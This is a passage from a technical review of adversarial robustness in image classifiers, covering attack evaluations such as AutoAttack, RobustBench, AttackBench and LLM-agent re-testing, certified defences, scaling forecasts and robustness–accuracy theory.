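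They had picked one paper for each distinct idea from three leading conferences and published every result. In all but one case, the designers of the defence replied and agreed that the new attack worked. None of the attacks needed a new technique, and all were simpler than those in the original papers.

Some designers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence but did not adapt it to their own. Others left a preprocessing step out of the attack, or attacked every part of a complicated defence at once when only one or two parts determined the outcome.

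A less obvious fault is an attack whose loss function can be highest for an image that doesn't fool the defence. Suppose a defence combines a classifier with a detector that rejects any image scoring above 1. A successful adversarial example has to be misclassified and also score no higher than 1. Suppose the attack maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's score, and two images are both misclassified. The first has a loss of 5 and a score of 2, which gives 3, and the second has a loss of 1 and a score of 0.5, which gives 0.5. The attack returns the first image, which the detector rejects, and misses the second, which would have fooled the whole defence. More steps or restarts don't fix this. Tramèr and colleagues found loss functions of this kind in several of the thirteen evaluations.

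They also found several defences that were less robust in combination with adversarial training than adversarial training was alone, as with thermometer encoding.

No single attack would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### AutoAttack

A standard test can still catch the common faults. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. It has no settings to tune, so nobody can weaken it by choosing them badly. Its four attacks run one after another, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the network misclassify.

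The first attack is Auto-PGD (APGD) with the usual cross-entropy loss. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its results depend heavily on the size chosen. APGD starts with steps of twice the budget to explore the whole permitted region. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best image found so far.

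The second attack is APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If y is the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits, the basic form is

DLR = −( z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

With logits of 5, 1 and −3, and the first class correct, the DLR loss is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −400/800, which is still −0.5. Scaling up the logits, which flattened the cross-entropy loss in defensive distillation, therefore doesn't change the DLR loss. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and tries nine wrong classes in turn. On one CIFAR-10 network with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to zero.

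FAB, the third attack, looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer instead of the highest loss within the budget. Square Attack, the fourth, makes random changes and keeps those that help. Because it uses only the network's output scores, it still works when the gradient is useless.

Croce and Hein ran all four attacks on 49 published networks without random components. The table shows how many times each attack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, and the furthest it fell short of the best of the four on any network.

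| Attack | Lower than reported | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| APGD, DLR | 45 of 49 | under 12 points |
| FAB | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |
| All four together | 48 of 49 | – |

The DLR attack is usually the strongest of the four on colour photographs. On MNIST, Square Attack reduced accuracy below the reported figure for all nine networks. Combining the attacks helps because they succeed on different images. On one CIFAR-10 network, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 31.19%, and all four together reduced it to 29.35%.

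AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy by more than 10 points for 13 of the 49 networks and by more than 30 points for eight. The largest fall was on MNIST, from 64.25% to zero. Most adversarially trained networks lost between two and six points. Only a network trained with the linearity penalty LLR showed no drop. Qin and colleagues had reported 52.81% for it after an attack with 180 restarts, and AutoAttack gave 52.84% with much less computation.

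For defences with random components, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step. In all nine tests, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and in seven the difference was more than 10 points.

### The entry rules of RobustBench

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A very small change to an image can alter which outputs are kept, so the gradient is almost useless to an attacker. The defence's designers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. Accuracy was 32.34% under the best gradient-based attack in AutoAttack, 20.44% under Square Attack, and 18.50% under all four AutoAttack attacks together. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, accuracy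 fell to 7.40%.

RobustBench, the public ranking they built around AutoAttack, therefore accepts only certain kinds of network. A network must:

- have gradients that are not generally zero;
- give the same output every time for the same image;
- not run an optimisation loop while classifying.

These rules closely match the three forms of obfuscated gradient. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break the rules and come without a proof usually make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. The rules also exclude from the ranking defences that do work, including randomised smoothing, which needs random noise. Croce and colleagues say they would relax the rules if someone found a reliable standard test for such defences.

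An entry also needs a public paper and the trained weights, which the designers may share privately. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves. If designers supply only their own AutoAttack result, the entry is labelled "unverified", and the organisers may remove it if they never receive the weights. If another attack lowers accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the ranking also shows the lower accuracy. The software gives a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. At the time of the paper, k-Winners-Take-All was the only entry with this warning.

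*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark of adversarial robustness. It criticises RobustBench's ranking for including no ordinarily trained networks, which hides how much accuracy on unperturbed inputs the robust networks lose.

### Mistakes in the attack code

A standard attack is useful only if it is implemented correctly. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. They limited how many forward and backward passes each attack could make. They recorded the best adversarial example each attack found, because many implementations return only the last image they tried.

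Their score, called optimality, covers every budget at once. For each attack, they plot robust accuracy against the budget and measure the area under the curve. A stronger attack brings accuracy down sooner and leaves a smaller area. They build a reference curve by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. The score is

( rectangle − area for this attack ) / ( rectangle − area for the reference )

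where the rectangle is the clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. Suppose the clean accuracy is 0.9 and the reference reaches zero at a budget of 8, so the rectangle is 7.2. If the reference has an area of 3.2 and the attack an area of 4.2, the score is 3.0/4.0, or 75%. A score of 100% means that an attack matched the best known result on every image. An attack that nobody has invented yet could still do better.

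In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a summary published in December 2025, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues report large differences between programs that are supposed to run the same attack. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the software library AdvLib and 26% in another library, ART. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. APGD's original code did well, so this result doesn't cast doubt on AutoAttack. But someone who tested a network with the ART version could, without making a mistake, conclude that the network was far more robust than it is.

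The benchmark also turned up five programming errors. Some attacks crashed, for example because of mistakes in how they numbered the classes.

### AI agents that re-test defences

Re-testing defences by hand is slow. By 2025, researchers had shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences were ineffective, but a much larger number had never been checked. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, measured whether language models could do this work, in effect testing Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

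They started from 612,495 research papers and narrowed them down to 211 that described sufficiently different defences and had public code. They could get the code running within a few hours per paper for only 46 of these. The main obstacles were outdated software and missing instructions. Those 46 papers supplied 51 working implementations. Another 24 came from an online course, whose teachers had rewritten published defences to make them easy to study.

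The agent, a language model that can run code and read the results, gets the defence's code and 1,000 images. It succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy within the usual budget. The work has four stages. These are the numbers of real-world defences, out of 51, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through each stage in early 2025:

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
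| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Get a one-step attack to work | 13 |
| Get a many-step attack to work | 11 |

Obfuscated gradients caused many of the failures. In one case, the model made up a gradient for an operation that had none, returning the sum of the input pixels, which was useless for finding adversarial examples. The models also failed to break any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

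The conference version of the benchmark, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), has the latest published scores:

| Agent | Real-world defences | Course exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

These results already qualify the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. They come from mid-2025 models, and the much stronger models of late 2026 would probably do better. A failed attack in the benchmark is no evidence that the defence works, and a successful one doesn't always refute the original paper, because some of the implementations are simplified or come from other researchers.

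### Proof by adding noise

Attacks set only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and the lower limit has to come from certificates.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain certificates by turning any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image, g runs f on many copies of it, each with random Gaussian noise added, and gives the most common answer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes this as smoothing out jagged stretches of the decision boundary.

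Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise per pixel value. Suppose f answers A on a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up, B, on a share p_B. An attacker now moves the image by δ, and the question is how long A is certain to stay ahead. The argument goes as follows:

1. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. The proof assumes nothing about f except the two shares, so it has to allow for the arrangement that hurts A most. In that arrangement, a flat boundary stands at right angles to δ, and f answers A only on the side that the cloud is leaving. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other arrangement is worse.)
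3. Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(t) be the share of a bell curve that lies below t standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The boundary then starts at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of the image. After the move, A's share is still at least Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).
4. By the same reasoning in reverse, B's share is at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ ).

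A is certain to win as long as its lowest possible share is above B's highest possible share. That is true for every change with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

If the noise is 0.25 and the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32, because Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If the attacker moves the image by 0.2, A's share is still at least 68%. At 0.32, both shares could be 50%. The formula can't guarantee a larger radius without more information about f, because a linear classifier's answer changes at that distance.

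The result uses stability under random noise, which ordinary networks often have, to certify stability against a search for adversarial examples. The certified radius is much smaller than the noise, for the same reason that random noise was such a weak attack in Szegedy and colleagues' tests. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise of 0.25 per value has a total length of about 13.9, which is 43 times the certified radius in this example. More noise would give a larger radius if the shares stayed the same, but they change because noisier images are harder to classify.

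The two shares can't be computed exactly for a large network, so the method estimates them by sampling. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out. Suppose certifying an image involves running the network on 100,000 noisy copies of it. If f answers A on all of them, we can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99993. With noise of 0.25, this certifies a radius of about 0.95, the largest possible with that many samples.

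*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* also applies the certificate to adversarial examples, to prove that the smoothed network gives the same wrong answer for every input within some distance of the example. When the proof succeeds, the adversarial example lies in a region of wrong answers rather than a tiny pocket.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images against every change shorter than 0.5 in L2, when no other certified defence had worked on ImageNet. The guarantee is much weaker for other norms. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has about 150,000 values, so an L2 distance of 0.5 covers L-infinity changes of only about a third of one step on the 255-step scale. Researchers have tried other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* mentions a series of negative results about the method.

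### Networks with a built-in slope limit

The margin bound also gives certificates, but for ordinary networks the product of the layers' stretch factors is far too large for the certificates to be useful. Lipschitz-constrained networks avoid this problem by limiting every layer's stretch factor to at most 1, so the product is also at most 1.

One way to do this is to divide each layer's weights by their largest singular value. Operations that combine outputs can need scaling too. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) divides by √N where the network joins N outputs side by side, and by N where it adds them.

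Computing the certificate then requires one run of the network and one division. With the √2 correction for L2 changes, a lead of 0.6 certifies a distance of about 0.42. The method needs no sampling, and only rounding can introduce error. However, it restricts which functions a network can learn, while smoothing works with any classifier that stays accurate on noisy inputs.

Since the slope is fixed, training can't reduce the loss by scaling up the logits, so it has to widen the correct answer's lead over the others. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* uses a scaling factor in the loss to control how wide the leads become. If the factor is large, even a small lead gives a low loss, and training concentrates on getting as many answers right as possible. Reducing the factor makes training continue to widen the leads, which raises the certified distances but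 lowers accuracy somewhat.

Lipschitz networks have improved over the past decade. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrowing gap between the robustness these networks can guarantee and the robustness researchers measure by attacking them. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales them up to billions of weights and beats earlier Lipschitz networks on nearly every measure for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

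### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certificate for the whole budget. The table compares it with accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, for L2 changes. AOL and SLL are Lipschitz networks from 2022 and 2023. *LipNeXt* beat every result except the AOL figure, which was still the best in that comparison in January 2026. The last two rows are the most and least robust of five adversarially trained networks that Croce and Hein tested in 2020.

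| Network | Budget | Clean | Certified | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 0.42 | 71.6% | 49.0% | – |
| SLL | 0.42 | 73.3% | 47.1% | – |
| Best of five, adversarial training | 0.5 | 91.08% | – | 72.91% |
| Weakest of five, adversarial training | 0.5 | 88.02% | – | 66.09% |

The certified networks have a slightly smaller budget, 0.42 rather than 0.5, which favours them. A network that withstands every change up to 0.5 also withstands every change up to 0.42, so at equal budgets the gap between the best networks is at least 24 points.

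Most of the gap is already present on clean images, where the AOL network's accuracy is 19 percentage points lower than that of the best adversarially trained network, presumably because the slope limit makes it harder to fit the data. AOL certifies 68% of the images its network classifies correctly, while the adversarially trained network still classifies 80% of its own correctly under attack.

Some of the remaining difference arises because the certificate assumes that the network is as steep as the limit allows in the worst direction around every image. This is rarely true, so some images without a certificate still have no adversarial example within the budget. The AOL network's accuracy under a good attack would therefore probably be higher than 49%.

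The figures for adversarial training are only upper limits, so they could also be too high. But AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracies of those five networks by 0.1 to 3.9 points, so it would be surprising if a better attack closed a gap of 24 points.

The gap between clean and certified accuracy is wider on harder data. BRONet, a Lipschitz network from 2025, has a clean accuracy of 41.2% on Tiny-ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 12.1% at a perturbation radius of 0.42. *LipNeXt* improves on these results.

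On MNIST, a network's accuracy under attack can be close to the accuracy that proofs guarantee. The network that did best under AutoAttack in Croce and Hein's tests, at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, was trained to be easy to certify. Its accuracy was 93.96% under AutoAttack, and the certificates guarantee 93.32%. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between those two figures, and no future attack within that budget can push it below 93.32%.

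## The strongest robust image classifiers and what they cost

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* listed a MeanSparse network as the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.60% on clean images. Those figures come from the AutoAttack column of the RobustBench ranking. The ranking also has a column for the best attack that anyone has tried, and there the same network scores 73.10%. That puts it just behind the network it was built on, a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024 with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy, which is the current leader. (The two numbers in the name mean 94 layers, each 16 times as wide as in a standard residual network.)

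MeanSparse adds a step to a network that has already been adversarially trained. When an internal value is close to its average, the step replaces it with that average, which is meant to remove the attacker's small changes and little else. The step's output is constant within that range, which shatters the gradient. The lower score comes from an attack that uses Athalye and colleagues' smooth replacement for the step on the backward pass.

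| Data set and base network | Base network alone | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain turns into a loss. Two of the losses are well under a percentage point, so MeanSparse may make no difference there. MeanSparse networks also rank first in *VanillaBench* on ImageNet (62.12% at 4/255) and for L2 changes on CIFAR-10 (87.28%). Both figures come from AutoAttack alone and may be too high for the same reason.

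### Where thirty points came from

The networks below trace the rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2017, using the best attack that RobustBench lists for each.

| Year | Main change | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
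| 2020 | Extra photographs, larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | The same, with a redesigned network | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images, larger network | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Most rows in the ranking differ in several ways at once, but some allow closer comparisons. Better training methods account for much of the improvement. By 2022, a WideResNet-34-10 trained without extra images had reached 58.04% robust accuracy, 14 points above Mądry and colleagues' network of the same design.

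Extra training images also substantially improved both robust and clean accuracy. A version of the 2020 network in the table trained on CIFAR-10 alone has a robust accuracy of 57.14%, almost 9 points lower, and its clean accuracy is nearly 6 points lower.

Since 2021, synthetic images have largely replaced extra photographs. They come from a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps. A diffusion model trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images can produce as many new ones as needed. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with a million synthetic images reached 64.20% robust accuracy in 2021, and one trained with 100 million reached 66.10% later that year. In 2023, 50 million images from a better generator raised this to 70.69%, though the rest of the training recipe had also changed.

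It's a little odd that this works, because the generator was trained only on photographs that the classifier could have used directly. One explanation is that a stream of new images prevents robust overfitting, since the classifier rarely trains on the same image twice and so can't memorise it. The generator may also have learned something about images that adversarial training misses. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) offers some support for the second explanation. Its method trains the classifier on synthetic images and also aligns the classifier's internal representations with those of the diffusion model. It reports consistent improvements on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including with 50 million synthetic images.

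Network size matters less than data. With 100 million synthetic images, robust accuracy was 58.50% for a small 18-layer network, 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16. Redesigning the network added only 0.4 points in 2023.

### Forecasting the limit

The current leader comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. To find out whether more compute would close the rest of the gap, they trained many models of different sizes, fitted a formula to their losses and extrapolated, as is usual for language models.

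They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from seven generator settings. Their main formula for the loss on attacked test images is

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data set grows. E is what remains when both are infinite. B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of synthetic and real images that is zero for a perfect match. Their generators ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65.

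They fitted most of the constants to 40 training runs with the best generator, and fitted the two constants for image quality to runs with three other generators. The formula then accurately predicted the losses for two generators left out of the fit.

A training run takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with 6 × N × D for a language model. The count is higher because the network reuses its weights across the image and because training includes attack steps. For a fixed number of operations C, L is lowest when the network size N is proportional to C^0.48 and the data set size D to C^0.52. With a hundred times more computing, the best choice is therefore a network about 9 times larger, trained on about 11 times as many images.

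Bartoldson and colleagues tested this advice. According to the formula, the 2023 record network was too large for its data, so they used the same amount of training computation on a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. With more computation, they reached 73.71%.

The long-range forecast is that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, about the same as estimated human performance, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. By the forecast's compute formula, that is about 700 million times what the record network required.

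Both numbers are much less certain than the advice on network size. The largest run in the fit used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the forecast extrapolates across more than nine powers of ten. The plateau also depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also tried a plain power law, which has no E and so never levels off. For one generator, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the 0.56 that the formula with E gives as the lowest possible loss for that generator. Nobody has trained a network large enough to test either prediction.

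No one seems to have directly tested the forecast by Bartoldson and colleagues since it was made. *VanillaBench* notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds a scaling law in which every tenfold increase in the number of weights lowers the attack success rate by about 13 points. However, its attacks include random noise, geometric masks and pasted objects, rather than a gradient search within a small perturbation budget. Its fitted line would reach zero at about 35 billion weights, so the trend can't hold indefinitely. The 2026 work on diffusion models is also relevant, because the forecast extrapolates from one training method and a better method would shift the whole curve.

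### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

If 90% is a ceiling, something must prevent even an ideal classifier from getting the last tenth right. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the test images were the cause. They gave the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong to three members of their team and to GPT-4. Each picked one of the ten classes for every image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

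The people got about 64% of the attacked images right on average. If they also got all the other 7,371 test images right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 got 44% of the attacked images right, which would give it 85.31% on the same assumption.

The frequently quoted figure of 10% is this average human error. It overstates the share of spoiled images, since people also mislabelled some of the clean CIFAR-10 images, which are small and blurry. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had made the image look like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed nothing recognisable.

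Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap is about 17 points either way, so invalid images explain why the highest achievable accuracy might be below 100%, but not why networks are so far below that maximum.

Three colleagues are a small sample, and the images they saw were made to fool a network. Images designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further. The match between the human accuracy of 90.46% and the forecast plateau may also be partly coincidence. Attacks on more robust networks tend to produce images that fool people more often, so the human figure could change as networks improve.

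*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) similarly argues that changes of 8/255 to CIFAR-100 images can alter the class a person sees. The paper is defending a method that others had reported broken, and its own robust accuracy figure of above 20% is preliminary. Still, the usual definition of an adversarial example requires the correct label to stay the same, which can no longer be assumed for every image at this budget.

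### The loss of clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* measures how much clean accuracy robust networks lose by comparing all 186 robust networks in four RobustBench rankings with ordinary networks. Its fairest comparison is with an ordinary network of the same architecture. For 94 of the robust networks, nobody had published the clean accuracy of such a network, so *VanillaBench* uses a related architecture instead, comparing a robust WideResNet-70-16, for instance, with an ordinary WideResNet-40-8. The last column excludes these substitutes.

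| Data set and budget | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Gap, all matches | Gap, same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 networks) |

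The substitutes matter mainly on CIFAR-100, where they add 3.5 points to the gap. Only ten networks there have an exact match, however. On ImageNet every match is exact, but the ordinary networks from one of the main sources were trained with an older recipe. A newer recipe would probably widen the gap.

These averages include many old and weak networks. The current leader's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 93.68%. No one has published the accuracy of an ordinary WideResNet-94-16, but a much smaller WideResNet-28-10 scores 94.78% on RobustBench and 96.0% in the paper that introduced the design. The robust network is therefore about one to two points less accurate on CIFAR-10, though the comparison favours it because it trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images.

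The ten most robust networks are less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifier of any architecture. They trail it by 5.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100.

### Whether the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which agrees with the correct label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each of which is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted very slightly towards the label.

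Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each shifted by 0.03. One alone is almost useless, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its shift is three standard deviations. A classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 can move every weak feature's shift from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

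This holds for any combination of the features. After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier that gets the first right must get the second wrong. If its clean error is δ, its accuracy under this attack can be at most 19δ, where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy.

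Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, objected that real image classes don't overlap like this. They measured the L-infinity distance between images with different labels and found that the closest pair in the CIFAR-10 training set is about 0.21 apart, or 54 steps on the 255-step scale. A classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest image in the data set would therefore withstand any change of less than 27 steps to those images, well above the budget of 8. They concluded that the trade-off comes from the way people train networks.

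Their measurement is less decisive than it looks. In the constructed example, two random inputs from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by far more than 0.12, twice the attacker's budget, in at least one of the 10,000 features. A sample from that problem would therefore pass the same test, even though no classifier can do well on new inputs. A function that memorises the positions of known images may classify new ones poorly, and nearest-neighbour classifiers do perform poorly on CIFAR-10.

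In the human study, an attack of 8 steps was enough to make several hundred images look like something else or like nothing at all, even though any two photographs of different classes in the data set are at least 54 steps apart. The nearest image that a person would label differently can therefore be much closer than the nearest one in the data set. Some loss of robust accuracy at 8/255 is unavoidable, because the original label is no longer correct for those altered images.

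The rankings suggest that clean accuracy need not fall as much as it does. Extra data has raised clean and robust accuracy together. MixedNUTS, a 2024 system, combines the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one, and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists it at 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the best single robust network. Its clean accuracy is almost 8 points higher and its robust accuracy less than a point lower, although it also used extra real data. Much of the loss in clean accuracy seems to come from method and data, with a smaller part that no method could remove at this perturbation size.

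### How many examples robust learning needs

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied how much data robustness requires, using a case simple enough to solve. Each of two classes is a cloud of points around its own centre, and the two centres are mirror images of each other.

Suppose an input has 10,000 values, each centred on +1 or −1 depending on the class, with noise of standard deviation 6. A simple learner flips the sign of the examples from the second class, averages all the examples and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Even with a single training example, the classifier's clean accuracy is about 99.7%.

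If an attacker can change each value by 0.5, a quarter of the distance between the centres, the classifier's accuracy drops to almost zero. With ten training examples, accuracy under attack is about 86%, and matching the original 99.7% takes about twenty. The average of a few examples still contains a lot of noise. The effects of that noise mostly cancel on a clean input but add up under an FGSM step.

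The number of examples needed in this problem grows with ε²√d, where d is the number of input values, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. They also found that the extra examples are unnecessary if every original value is either +1 or −1, because a classifier can first round each input value back to the nearer of the two, which removes the attack's changes. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained had learned to do something similar with its thresholds.

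Two theorems from 2026 seem at first to contradict this result, but they concern the worst case over all possible data instead of one particular problem. The usual measure of difficulty in that setting is the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Ordinary learning needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the VC dimension divided by the acceptable error. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robust learning needs at most a constant multiple of that number, whatever changes the attacker may make. The best previous bound could grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

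One round of adversarial training isn't enough. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that for some families of classifiers, even with a VC dimension of 1, any method that outputs a single member of the family can fail. Both new methods therefore train many classifiers on random parts of the data and combine their predictions by voting.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's version keeps each example with probability one half. Their proof sets one example aside at a time and asks whether the vote of classifiers trained on the others gets it right under attack. It goes roughly as follows:

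1. Assume that some member of the family is perfectly robust on the training data. Each classifier in the vote is then perfectly robust on its own part of the data, so it can be wrong only on examples that it left out.
2. To be wrong on r particular examples, a classifier has to leave out all r of them. Only one subset in 2^r does so.
3. Suppose the vote fails on q of the examples set aside. Then at least a sixteenth of all subsets must produce a classifier that is wrong on a fifth or more of those q.
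4. The VC dimension limits how many different patterns of errors are possible. With q large, there are too few patterns, each too rare, to make up a sixteenth of all subsets. The sums work out only if q is at most 60 times the VC dimension.

With a VC dimension of 100 and a million examples, the vote fails on at most 6,000 of them, or 0.6%.

Schmidt and colleagues' result is consistent with the theorems because requiring robustness can make an easy problem harder without making the worst case worse. Their problem is unusually easy for ordinary learning. Linear classifiers with 10,000 inputs have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so the theorems guarantee good results only with many thousands of examples, but the simple learner above needed one example without an attacker and about twenty with an attacker.

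It is unclear how much of this carries over to CIFAR-10. The theorems assume that training finds the best possible robust classifier, but training with PGD only approximates it. Montasser also proved that for some families of classifiers the number of training runs must grow exponentially with the VC dimension, however many examples there are, whereas three runs are enough for ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether this kind of vote would reduce robust overfitting in real networks.

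### How many weights a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, looked at network size instead. Suppose a network with p weights fits n training examples with d input values each, including the noise in their labels. Their law is that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the network's Lipschitz constant is at least

√( n·d / p )

on a scale where inputs and outputs both have a typical size of about 1. A network can fit n examples with about n weights, but to do it smoothly it needs about n × d.

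CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values, so n × d is about 154 million. A network with 50,000 weights would have a slope of at least √3,072, or about 55. For 53 million weights, the size of a WideResNet-28-12, the limit is 1.7. For the 267 million of a WideResNet-70-16 it is 0.76, so at that size the law is hardly a constraint any more. It is tempting to notice that the strongest CIFAR-10 networks have between 79 and roughly 365 million weights, but the estimate rests on several assumptions:

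- The images have to vary in all 3,072 dimensions. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and if photographs really vary in only 100 independent directions, the estimate falls from 154 million weights to 5 million.
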